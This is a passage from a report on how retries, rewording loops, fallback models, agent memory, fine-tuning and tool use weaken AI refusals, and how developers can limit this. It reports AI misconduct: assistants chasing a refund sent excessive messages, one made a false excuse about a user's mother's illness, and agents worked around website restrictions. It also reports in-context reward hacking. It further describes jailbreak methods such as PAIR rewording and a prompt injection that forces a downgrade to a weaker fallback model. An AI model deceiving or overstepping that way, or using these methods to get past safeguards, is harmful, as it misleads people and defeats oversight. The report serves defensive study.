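| False refusals on XSTest | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 72.7% | 75.9% |

Removing the refusals nearly tripled harmful answers on HarmBench but lowered false refusals by only about one percentage point. Adding 200,000 purpose-made safety examples to the filtered data worked far better, cutting harmful answers to 3.1% with false refusals at 8.8%. The model was older and fairly small, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

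Ordinary performance tests would probably not reveal the damage. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes another open model, reports that removing the dedicated safety examples from the model's training data left most skills roughly the same and noticeably changed only the safety average.

Excluding harmful requests from the saved data does not fully solve the problem either. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on five ordinary, harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most versions were trained on only 1,600 examples. Most of the weakening came from general instructions and answers, which resemble the accepted outputs of a chatbot. Training on Alpaca, one such dataset, weakened refusals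 in all 21 resulting versions of the seven main models. Mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last position before the answer begins, however, the activations for harmful requests had become more like those for harmless ones. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

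Agents show a similar effect when trained on successful work. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of completed tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B as a web agent, success on legitimate tasks rose from 2% to 22%, while completion of harmful tasks rose from 24% to 62% and refusals fell from 32% to 8%. Some of the extra harmful completions may reflect greater skill. With two other models, refusals on the web tasks rose slightly, but harmful completions roughly doubled or more.

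Saved experience can weaken refusals even without training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that summarised strategies from three rounds of software repair and then had those summaries in its prompt. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the summaries should restore the original behaviour, whereas a developer who has trained a model on a loop's outputs cannot reverse the effect so easily.

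None of these studies trained one model on a loop's accepted outputs and another on its first attempts, so the loop's own effect remains unmeasured. A developer who also saves the rejected attempts can make this comparison and return the correct refusals among those attempts to the training data.

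## Rephrasing and self-correction: attempts that learn from the last one

Attempts in the best-of-n attack are *blind* because they don't use the target's earlier replies, so later attempts are no better targeted than the first. An attempt is *informed* if the software or model preparing it has access to something from the previous attempt, such as the output, an error message or a critic's complaint. Self-correction is always informed. A rewording loop is informed only if the rewriter reads the refusal.

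Information from failed attempts can greatly shorten a search. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible wordings gets an answer. Trying them in random order takes about 500 attempts on average. If each failure revealed which half of the remaining wordings contained the right one, about ten attempts would be enough. A compiler error can be nearly that informative, because it often points to the faulty line. Refusals usually contain much less information. Some identify the part of the request that caused the problem or offer a milder alternative, but others contain only an apology.

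Returning a refusal to the model that produced it can also make the model more likely to refuse again, because language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. A loop that passes the refusal only to a separate rewriter avoids this problem.

### Rewording by another model

PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known automated system for rewording refused requests. One language model writes a prompt and revises it using the target's reply and a judge's score, until the judge rates the reply harmful or the attempts run out. The paper's title, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, indicates roughly how many attempts this takes, whereas random misspelling can take thousands.

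A developer who adds an innocent "rewrite the prompt if it fails" step builds most of what PAIR uses, including a rewriter, a target and a test for success. The developer's rewriter is told to obtain a usable answer rather than a harmful one, as PAIR's is. But if the user's request is harmful and the test counts refusals as failures, the answers that count as usable are the harmful ones. The developer's loop is probably much weaker at getting past refusals, since it usually stops after a few rounds and nobody has told its rewriter to disguise anything. The rewriter may also refuse to work on the request.

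Evidence on how much a rewriter gains from past failures is mixed. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on six models from 2024 succeeded more often, with the same number of queries, when the attacker kept a record of why earlier tries had failed. But in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, hiding the target's replies from the attacking model barely reduced its success. Seeing a refusal may help little unless the attacker also works out the reason for it.

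For a developer, it matters most whether the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A model rewrote each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The target model answered 263 of the 265 new versions in all four fresh attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, it would have done this for about 29. None of the requests came from the harmful test sets.

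A rewrite of this kind can be a good outcome, because the user gets an explanation the model will give and the refusal of the original request stands. If the rewriter keeps the original aim and only softens the language, the loop is closer to a jailbreak. Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect requests showed how much softer language can matter. Jordan did not test rewrites that ask for the same thing in other words, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new wording alone.

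Refusals often suggest an acceptable alternative. When Jordan sent Claude Opus 5 deliberately excessive requests, 90% of its refusals ended with an offer to do something else, compared with 66% for Haiku 4.5. A rewriter that takes up such an offer presumably uses the refusal as the provider would want.

### Refusals that stay in the conversation

A chat program normally keeps the whole conversation, so the model reads its own refusal before answering the next message. Jordan's main experiment tested what this does to a more modest follow-up. Its 60 questions each asked for a negative opinion about some class of real institution. In one condition, the model first received an exaggerated version of the question, which it nearly always declined. In another, it first answered a harmless factual question. The table shows how often five of the nine models then answered the modest question:

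| Model | Asked directly | After declining the exaggerated version | After a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

After an earlier refusal, Haiku, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini were more likely to refuse the next request than when asked it directly, while the two Opus models were less likely to. But a harmless earlier question lowered compliance on all nine models, and by more than the refused request did, so much of the apparent effect of a refusal may come from having any earlier exchange in the conversation. The modest question was also a concession, and repeating the same request in a loop involves no concession.

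The gains on the Opus models did not carry over to requests for usable content. On refused prompts from public test sets, which mostly asked for such content, no model became significantly more compliant after declining a larger request, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 percentage points. Jordan attributes this to a model's tendency to stick to the position it took in its last turn. A model that has just declined to write a long set of instructions would contradict itself by writing a short one.

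An older result suggests a much stronger effect but is harder to interpret. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had a model conduct five-turn conversations designed to draw out harmful answers. It succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.6% of those that opened with a refusal. The refusal may not have caused the difference, since models presumably refuse the most obviously harmful openings, and the overall figure also includes conversations in which the first answer was harmful. A 2023 experiment cited by Jordan provides better evidence of causation. Researchers inserted made-up examples of refusals into the context, and attacks succeeded less often.

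Newer models also seem better at maintaining a refusal when a person keeps pushing. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared sixty models in nine scenes and found that newer models held their position more often than older ones. A retry loop that only adds "please try again" to the conversation may therefore be less effective than one that starts over with new wording.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

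Failed actions can have a similar hold on the next attempt. When an agent calls a tool incorrectly, most scaffolds add the failed call and the error message to the transcript and ask the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this helps six small open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure was the change in the log-probability of writing the faulty call again:

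*G* = log P(call, before the attempt) − log P(call, after the recorded failure)

*G* was negative for all six models, whereas it would be positive if they learned from the error. The probability of choosing the faulty call from four candidates rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the message's effect from that of the faulty call. The models were still much more likely than before to make the faulty call. The call's presence in the transcript alone accounted for 83% of the effect, apparently because the models copied it. More detailed error messages made almost no difference.

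Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks by itself under different scaffolds:

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error stay in the transcript | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
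| The scaffold deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| The call stays, but the software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step produced the most repeats because the model always chose its top-scoring token, so the same input gave the same output. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Reducing repeats did not necessarily lead to more solved tasks. In one run, when the software blocked a repeat, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it. Instructing the model not to repeat itself was the only change that clearly raised success, and Gumaan could not explain why.

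Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, but that the failed action must not be added to it. A loop that rewords a refused request and leaves out the refusal meets both conditions. Advice for keeping agents from getting stuck could therefore also help a loop get past refusals. This is an inference, because Gumaan studied faulty tool calls, not refusals. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the problem was milder in the larger model of each family.

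Some evidence suggests a related problem in more capable agents. Gumaan cites Yang (2026), which found that on a standard set of software repairs, a failed attempt left in the context made the next one more likely to fail. Treating the attempts as independent, as the usual formula for repeated attempts does, overestimated the success rate within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points. The formula could also overestimate how often a loop overturns a refusal that stays in the conversation.

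### Critics and feedback loops

Two systems from 2023 established the usual forms of self-correction. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises its own output and revises it, possibly several times. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads these notes before the next one. Both teams were trying to improve answers rather than reduce refusals.

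A critic can make refusals more or less likely. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, traces Self-Refine partly to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier demonstration that models can evaluate outputs against written principles. A critic with a principle against harmful help could turn a compliant draft into a refusal, while one that scores only completeness would probably rate a refusal poorly and prompt a revision.

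Critics also make mistakes, and a loop can amplify them. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when a model, with no change to its weights, raises its score from an imperfect critic during a conversation while the real quality of its work stagnates or falls. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge, and revised each of 23 essays five times. The researchers repeated this in four settings that varied how many earlier rounds each role could read, which gave 92 series of revisions per model. Three people graded every version on the judge's ten-point scale.

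With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which read each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was clear only when the author and judge could read the same number of earlier rounds; otherwise it was statistically insignificant. With GPT-4, the problem was milder, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

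Pan and colleagues also describe a study from the same year, with a different Pan as first author, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement and the tweets became more toxic. This is closer to the danger with refusals, because the loop improved the measured quality at the expense of an unmeasured one.

A more recent experiment by Shao and colleagues did measure refusals. They used an automatic optimiser to improve a coding system built on Qwen 2.5 72B. The optimiser started with a single call to the model and tried 20 rounds of changes, keeping whatever did best on ordinary programming problems. The winning design generated three answers, then combined them or chose among them. On requests for harmful code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the original design to 5.6% with the winning one, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

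Selection explains part of this. In one case, the final step selected working malicious code over a harmless simulation, apparently because the malicious code was more detailed. If each of three answers had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. But Shao and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, where answers to the same prompt should rarely differ that much, so other changes in the design probably contributed too. Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

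Researchers have hardly tested the simplest case, in which a critic reads a refusal and the model revises it. A useful experiment would have the model revise the same refusals with a critic that checks for safety, with one that checks for completeness, and with no critic, then count how many revisions comply with the original request. Without such a test, researchers can mostly only infer how ordinary self-correction affects refusals.

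### Tool use and the original request

Agents that use tools also build each step on the last one, even when nothing has failed. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested whether this weakens refusals in multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They put 7,937 harmful requests with images to 11 models, with and without access to four tools. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text and run code. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with human graders on 97 of 100. The table shows the average share of requests that seven of the models failed to refuse across three test sets:

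| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 40.7% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

The failure rate rose for every model on every test set, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose even more, from 33.1% to 48.2%, for Gemini 3 Flash Agentic Vision, which uses Google's own built-in tools, so the researchers' scaffold was not the only cause.

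Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results push the harmful request into the background. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were rare when it called no tools and became more common with each call. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that is going to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools. In a better-controlled test, they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. The failure rate was almost the same, 34.2% compared with 34.0%, so using a tool seems to matter more than what it returns.

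The study also tested restating the request. After an agent that had used at least one tool gave its final answer, the scaffold discarded that answer, resent the original image and question word for word, and asked for a new answer without tools. The added message did not mention safety or suggest a refusal, but every model became more likely to refuse.

On average, restating the request reduced the failure rate by "7.6%", but Takehi and colleagues do not specify whether this is a relative change or percentage points. A relative reduction would be about 3 points, or half of the increase caused by tools, while a reduction of 7.6 points would more than cancel that increase. The researchers call the remedy partial, so the relative reading is more likely.

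This remedy is itself a retry loop, and it makes refusals more common. It discards the first answer whether or not that answer is a refusal, so it does not select for compliance. The test does not separate the effect of restating the request from the effect of making a second attempt without tools. A control that asked for a new answer without restating anything would separate the two.

Long transcripts cannot fully explain the weaker refusals. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful tasks in several forms. Refusal rates fell when the models could see a list of tools but were told to reply in words, and fell further when they were told to act. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the time in ordinary conversation, at most 55.1% with the tools visible, and 9.6% when told to use them.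 For gpt-oss-20b, a newer model, the corresponding rates were 99.8%, at most 88.9%, and 79.4%.

Across all eight models, the total fall ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because a judge model assessed the conversations, while the researchers counted harmful tool calls in the other conditions. Still, a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how often it refuses as an agent, even before any retry.

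### Memory of earlier tasks

Some agents carry lessons from one task to the next. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 risk report, these agents usually save interactions that received good feedback and retrieve similar ones for a new task. If users or automatic tests give refusals poor feedback, the memory will fill up with examples of compliance. Researchers call gradual harmful changes of this kind *misevolution*.

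The clearest evidence on refusals still comes from Shao and colleagues' coding agent, which refused far fewer requests for harmful code once its prompt included lessons saved from software repair. With these lessons, 54.4% of its responses were refusals, 20.6% were successful attacks, and the remaining quarter were neither. Telling the agent to treat the lessons only as references and to decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and reduced successful attacks to 13.1%.

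This experiment compared an agent with memories to one without, but it did not include an agent with an equally long, irrelevant text in its prompt. The agent may have learned from the memories to put task completion first, or the extra programming material may have made a request for harmful code look like routine work. The partial success of the instruction fits either explanation.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented records of past customer interactions in sales, service, medicine and finance. The models often copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. A medical assistant, for example, reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases with the records, while no model did so without them.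 Telling the models to treat the records as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Such changes can be sudden. In a simulated service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Soon afterwards it began offering refunds far too freely. Each check used only ten test questions, so the timing is uncertain, but one rewarded mistake may be enough to change later decisions.

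*MemEvoBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to 36 types of risk in seven domains, including memories contaminated by faulty tool results. Most of this work measures unsafe answers rather than refusals, and an agent can give a bad answer to a harmless question while remaining just as willing to refuse a harmful one. Shao and colleagues' work on a coding agent is one of the few direct tests of whether memory lowers refusal rates.

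### When someone else refuses

In all of these cases, the refusal comes from the model or its classifier. An agent may also persist when a company, a website or an official refuses it. By then the model has already agreed to help its user, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to how far it will go to get around someone else's refusal. A limit on retries may not help either, since each new email or form counts as a separate action.

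In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claim deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in 12 simulated weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. The user had asked the assistants to try everything, so the test shows how they behave under unusually strong encouragement. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

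Better recovery from errors could make this worse. Gumaan warns that an agent becomes more persistent when it stops repeating failed calls, and that one that keeps finding new things to try may do more damage than one that gets stuck. Gumaan therefore recommends keeping step limits and requiring confirmation before actions with outside effects.

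## What agent software does with a refusal

Whether a refusal triggers a retry depends largely on how it reaches the software. Web services mark each reply with a status code, where 200 means success and codes from 400 up mean an error. Anthropic's API returns status 200 for both a classifier's refusals and those the model writes, but it labels only the classifier's as refusals. A request that fails an input check, such as the one for copyright, gets an error with status 400.

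Code that handles network failures checks for errors, so it normally lets classifier refusals and written refusals through. A developer who wants to retry after a refusal has to add a rule. Pydantic AI, LiteLLM, UK AISI's test framework Inspect and Anthropic's API provide ways to do this, with different defaults and very different limits.

### Retry layers in Pydantic AI

The 18 network requests in Pydantic's example include resends by the provider's client library and the network layer. A refusal with status 200 triggers neither kind of resend, so the request gets at most three attempts, or six if a second model also receives refused requests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of compliance, the risk of a harmful answer is about 3% with three attempts, compared with about 17% with 18.

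A refusal has the following effects at the eight layers:

| Layer | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Network transport | None at status 200, but some settings resend after a 400 |
| Provider's client library | None at status 200 |
| Workflow engine that reruns failed steps | None at status 200 |
| Fallback to another model | Switches model if the developer has made refusals a trigger |
| Repeated model requests | Tries again if the developer's own code asks for it, up to 100 attempts per step |
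| Tool calls | None, because no tool call has failed |
| Final output | Asks again if the refusal does not fit the required format |
| Hooks around the model request | Asks again, with feedback, if the developer's own code asks for it |

The final-output layer is the most likely to retry refusals by accident, as in the form-filling loop described earlier. It allows one such retry by default.

One of Pydantic's examples for handling rate limits resends a request after any error status, up to ten attempts in all. A developer who copied it would also resend requests refused with status 400 for failing a copyright check. Another example on the same page retries only after four status codes, all of them for rate limits or server trouble, so it would not resend those refused requests.

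Fallback has a similar gap. Pydantic's *Models and Providers* explains that, by default, any API error sends the request to the next model. This includes a 400, because another model may accept what the first one rejected. A request blocked with an error can therefore reach a second model without anyone having decided that it should. Classifier refusals with status 200 don't trigger fallback unless the developer adds a rule for them. One of the sample rules does this in a single line, which treats a content-filter stop the same as an answer that reached the length limit.

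Even then, the rule works only when the agent waits for the complete response. If the agent streams its output, Pydantic's software accepts a refusal without a warning, because the reason the response stopped arrives only at the end. An agent could therefore overturn refusals in a developer's tests but let them stand for users, or the reverse.

Pydantic AI limits each run to 50 requests, but it counts only the responses that the agent accepts. Fallback attempts and network resends do not count, so the limit is a poor safeguard against repeated attempts. Pydantic recommends letting only one layer retry failed requests. If the network layer makes three attempts and the client library keeps its usual two retries, a failing request can go out nine times.

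### Switching companies with LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a developer switch models when a request causes a content-policy error, has too long a prompt, or fails for any other reason. According to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the software converts different companies' content-policy errors into one type. A developer can then use a single rule to send any request that Azure OpenAI blocks to Claude. The rule depends on which model blocked the request, not on the kind of harm, so a request about a pathogen and a violent scene for a novel would both go to Claude. Whether either gets an answer depends on the second company's safeguards.

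LiteLLM's documentation includes a sample rule for switching to an "uncensored" model, but the rule probably does less than its heading suggests. It looks for one refusal phrase written entirely in lower case, including the word "I", and the comparison is case-sensitive, so a refusal with normal capitals would not match. The sample is better evidence that some developers want to get around refusals than that they succeed.

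LiteLLM has also added controls that limit fallback. The software now checks that the user has permission to call a second model before trying it. Earlier releases skipped this check, so a blocked request could reach a model that the operator had closed to that user. An operator can switch fallback off for one request or for one customer's key. The usage log records how many fallbacks occurred and which model the user originally requested, and users cannot overwrite these entries. Neither entry includes the reason for the switch, so a reader cannot use them to distinguish an overturned refusal from an outage.

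### Retries in Inspect

UK AISI built Inspect to measure what models can do, and a run that stops at a refusal reveals little about that. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, by default the standard agent, `react`, does not retry refusals, while another agent, `deepagent`, retries up to three times per step. A 50-step task could therefore include 150 retries.

Only a stop by a content filter triggers these retries. With its default settings, the standard agent therefore stops after a classifier's refusal but answers a written refusal with the automatic message to proceed. This is probably the reverse of what a production system should do if the model's own refusals are better considered than the classifier's, though there is little evidence on that.

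UK AISI argues for retrying borderline requests, while Anthropic warns against resending a refused request to the same model. Both can be right, because the benefit of retrying depends on how consistently the filter blocks the request. Three retries get a borderline request through in 94% of cases if the filter stops it half the time, but achieve nothing if the filter always stops it. Retries may also work better in agents than in chat, because the model writes a new action each time, which gives an output classifier new text to assess.

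Inspect can also turn each refusal into a distinct type of error, so that it isn't mistaken for an ordinary failed task. But Inspect's general settings for rerunning failed samples treat this error like any other, so a developer who turns the option on to make refusals visible may cause the software to rerun the refused samples. An outside agent connected to Inspect may also catch every error, including this one, and carry on.

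### Anthropic's provider-run fallback

Anthropic's API can automatically switch to a fallback model when a model refuses. The developer can name up to three fallback models or choose the default setting, which lets Anthropic select one. Each named model must be on Anthropic's list of permitted fallbacks for the model that refused. According to UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.8 is the only permitted fallback for Claude Fable 5.

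The default handling of a refusal depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic's classifiers sort refusals into categories for cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and other harms. Some categories have a recommended fallback model. In the others, the refusal stands. Anthropic does not publish the full routing, but it says that attempts to extract reasoning have no recommended fallback, and it advises developers to change the prompt instead.

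After a switch, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This saves the cost of requests that the original model would predictably refuse again. It also keeps the conversation from testing the stronger model's safeguards on every turn. However, Anthropic describes the mechanism as best-effort and warns that the original model may be tried again at any time.

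The response names the model that answered, and a separate record lists every attempt with its token counts. A marker in the text shows where one model took over from another and gives the category of the refusal. UK AISI says the API does not report this category after a successful fallback, so Inspect may not yet use the newer field.

In June 2026, provider-run fallback worked only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a guide to the same launch, cites Anthropic's estimate that flagged cybersecurity and biology requests would affect under 5% of sessions. Fallback now covers several more models, but not Claude Haiku 5.5, where developers have to write the retry themselves or use Anthropic's client library.

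The advice to developers has changed too. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested rephrasing or modifying a refused request. It also suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4, which had "different usage restrictions". In the 2026 documentation, switching to another model comes first and is automated, although Anthropic still mentions rephrasing as one way to reset a conversation after a refusal.

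Falling back to other models, as the newer advice recommends, is safer than rephrasing the request. Fallback sends the same text once to each of a few approved models. Rephrasing can continue indefinitely and gives the classifier a different text each time, which made a classifier much easier to get past in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Charging for refusals

Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model produces no output. The stated purpose is "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". The charge applies to refusals over biological harm, competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning, the categories in which Anthropic measured few false positives as of September 2026. Refusals over cyberattacks and other harms are free if they come before any output. Once a model has begun to answer, the customer pays for the input and the partial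 output in every category.

For short prompts the charge is tiny. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at its launch, according to LiteLLM, so a refused prompt of 412 tokens, the length in Anthropic's example, would cost about 0.4 cents. Ten thousand refusals would cost about $41, which would hardly stop a determined attacker. With 200,000 tokens of context, an agent's refused request would cost $2, or about 20 cents if the server had already stored the whole context for reuse. The charge may therefore mainly discourage careless loops, because developers might not otherwise notice that their software was resending refused requests.

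Legitimate users also pay for requests that the classifier refuses by mistake. A low volume of false positives in biology could mean that the classifier is accurate or that few customers send biology requests. *RefusalBench* reports a high rate of false refusals, but that rate combines several companies' models and does not measure Anthropic's current classifier. A biology company would still want to know the rate on its own requests before accepting the charge.

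A refund gives developers another reason not to reword a refused request. Developers who switch models usually pay to process the conversation again, and Anthropic refunds part of that cost only if they resend the request unchanged. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, requires the retry to go to a valid fallback model.

### Does provider-run fallback erode safety?

Fallback, which sends a refused request to another model, works like a loop that selects against refusals. The argument for it is that one model's refusal need not mean that every model should refuse. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and each category according to the model's capability. A question about software flaws might be too risky for a model that could write a working attack but acceptable for one that could only explain the idea. The user could also have asked the weaker model directly, so fallback is convenient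 but does not give the user new access.

Franco tested disguised requests on the same two models used in the original fallback. If every refusal by Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, their rates of 0.04% and 0.17% would combine to at most about 0.21%, roughly five times Fable 5's rate but only slightly above Opus 4.8's. A fallback chain is about as resistant as its least resistant model, so its safety depends on whether that model is safe enough to offer by itself.

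This argument is weaker when the fallback model continues a streamed answer that the stronger model began, because a model that could not have devised a plan might still finish one. The fallback model may also have the stronger model's earlier turns in its context. The API passes on only the text of the interrupted answer, not the hidden reasoning, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

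Another objection is that an attacker could exploit the fallback against the user. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. In a November forum post, *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) points out that an attacker could include material about hacking to set off the classifier. The system would then hand the task to a weaker model, which may be easier to hijack. Because later requests go straight to the fallback model, one planted passage could keep the agent on the weaker model for about an hour.

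The post describes this attack as already working but gives no measurements. Franco's figures do not show whether it works either, because resisting a harmful request differs from resisting planted instructions. The attack is still plausible, and the capability argument does not address it, because a weaker model that is less useful to a criminal asking for help may be more useful to one trying to steal the user's data.

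hadad prefers a plain stop that tells the user what happened. This would remove the downgrade, but an attacker could still use planted text to interrupt the agent's work. For a chatbot without tools, provider-run fallback probably costs little safety, especially compared with a rewording loop or an unrestricted backup model. For an agent that reads untrusted pages and can send email or spend money, stopping is the better default.

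### Rules for developers

The safest simple policy is never to retry a refusal, but it leaves every false refusal in place. In the hypothetical service described earlier, when 1% of the 10,000 requests are harmful, the model wrongly refuses 495 legitimate requests and rightly refuses 98 harmful ones. Of these, the model answers about 25 legitimate requests and about four harmful ones if the software allows two retries.

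Software should distinguish a refusal from both an error and an ordinary answer. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* explains that, by default, any text in a filtered response becomes the agent's normal output, so a program might save an apology as if it were data. An optional setting raises a specific error instead. According to a proposal for the open-source agent framework DeerFlow, copied on Good First Issue, a safety stop is not a retry problem and should take precedence over any tool call in the same response. Otherwise the agent might carry out an action that the filter had interrupted.

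The new type also has to be exempt from general rules that retry all errors, or it will repeat the problem in Inspect. If accidental retries had been overturning refusals, exempting it prevents four harmful answers but also leaves up to 25 requests refused that retries would have rescued. The developer can recover some of those 25 by deliberately retrying selected refusals.

**Some refusals should be final.** Refusals could be sorted by harm, as in Anthropic's routing, so that a refusal over a biological weapon is final while one over a less harmful request may go to another model. An agent should also stop when outside material, rather than the user's request, seems to have triggered the classifier. If a fifth of the service's false refusals fell into final categories, 99 legitimate requests would stay refused. Resending would have got only about five of them answered, but fallback to another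 model might have got answers to many more. The loss would be much greater for a biology assistant or for a security team whose agent reads descriptions of attacks all day.

Anthropic advises developers to set a retry limit for each API request, because one turn can produce several refusals when an agent has subagents. This keeps legitimate work going, but the total number of attempts can grow with every step and subagent, so the whole task also needs a limit.

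Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a classifier independently stops 1% of attempts at a legitimate step and 10% of attempts at a harmful one. The table shows the chance that the agent finishes:

| Retries allowed | Legitimate task | Harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.5% |
| Three for the whole task | 99.8% | 21% |
| Three for each step | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

A limit of three retries for the whole task lets nearly all legitimate runs finish and still stops most harmful ones. A limit of three retries per step makes the classifier almost useless. How many legitimate runs finish depends on how well the classifier distinguishes legitimate steps from harmful ones. If it stopped 10% of attempts at legitimate steps, as it might for security research, only 21% of legitimate runs would finish under the whole-task limit.

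A low cap on retries does less harm in a chat service. At the rates in Jordan's tests, a cap of two retries would leave in place at most 9% of the false refusals that unlimited retries could overturn.

Agent software should log every overturned refusal, including the original request, each attempt, the reason for the retry and the model that finally answered. Pydantic's software already attaches a list of failed attempts to the accepted response, and Anthropic's API keeps a similar record. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss refusals returned with HTTP status 200.

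Anthropic recommends counting refusals and the responses that fallback models provide, then setting an alert on the gap between the two. A large gap means that fallback failed for many requests. A small gap also matters for safety, because it means that fallback models are answering almost every refused request. Logging adds no false refusals, but it requires storing sensitive requests, which some legitimate users may object to.

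Agent software can send doubtful cases to a person. Reviewing all 593 refusals in the example at two minutes each would take about 20 hours. If the software held back only the 29 answers that the loop obtained after a refusal, review would take about an hour. A reviewer who made no mistakes would release the 25 legitimate answers and block the four harmful ones.

The legitimate users would have to wait, and in a live chat a long wait is much the same as a refusal. The other 470 false refusals would remain unless the service also let users appeal. Human review therefore suits slow, valuable work, such as a laboratory's research agent, better than a free chatbot with millions of users.

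## Testing a model inside its scaffold

Companies usually test a model's safety by sending it each question once, with no software in between. A deployed product puts the model inside a scaffold that may make several attempts at each request, so a model that answers 1% of harmful requests in the usual test may answer more of them in the product.

The single-attempt score does limit how much resending can add. If *m* is the average chance that a harmful request succeeds on one attempt, then for independent attempts

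*m* ≤ ASR@*N* ≤ 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

If the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, the rate after three attempts is between 1% and 3%, and after a hundred it is between 1% and 63%. The rate stays at the lower limit if some requests always succeed and the rest never do, and it reaches the upper limit if all requests are equally likely to succeed. The upper limit does not hold for a loop that rewords requests.

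### Scaffolds without retries

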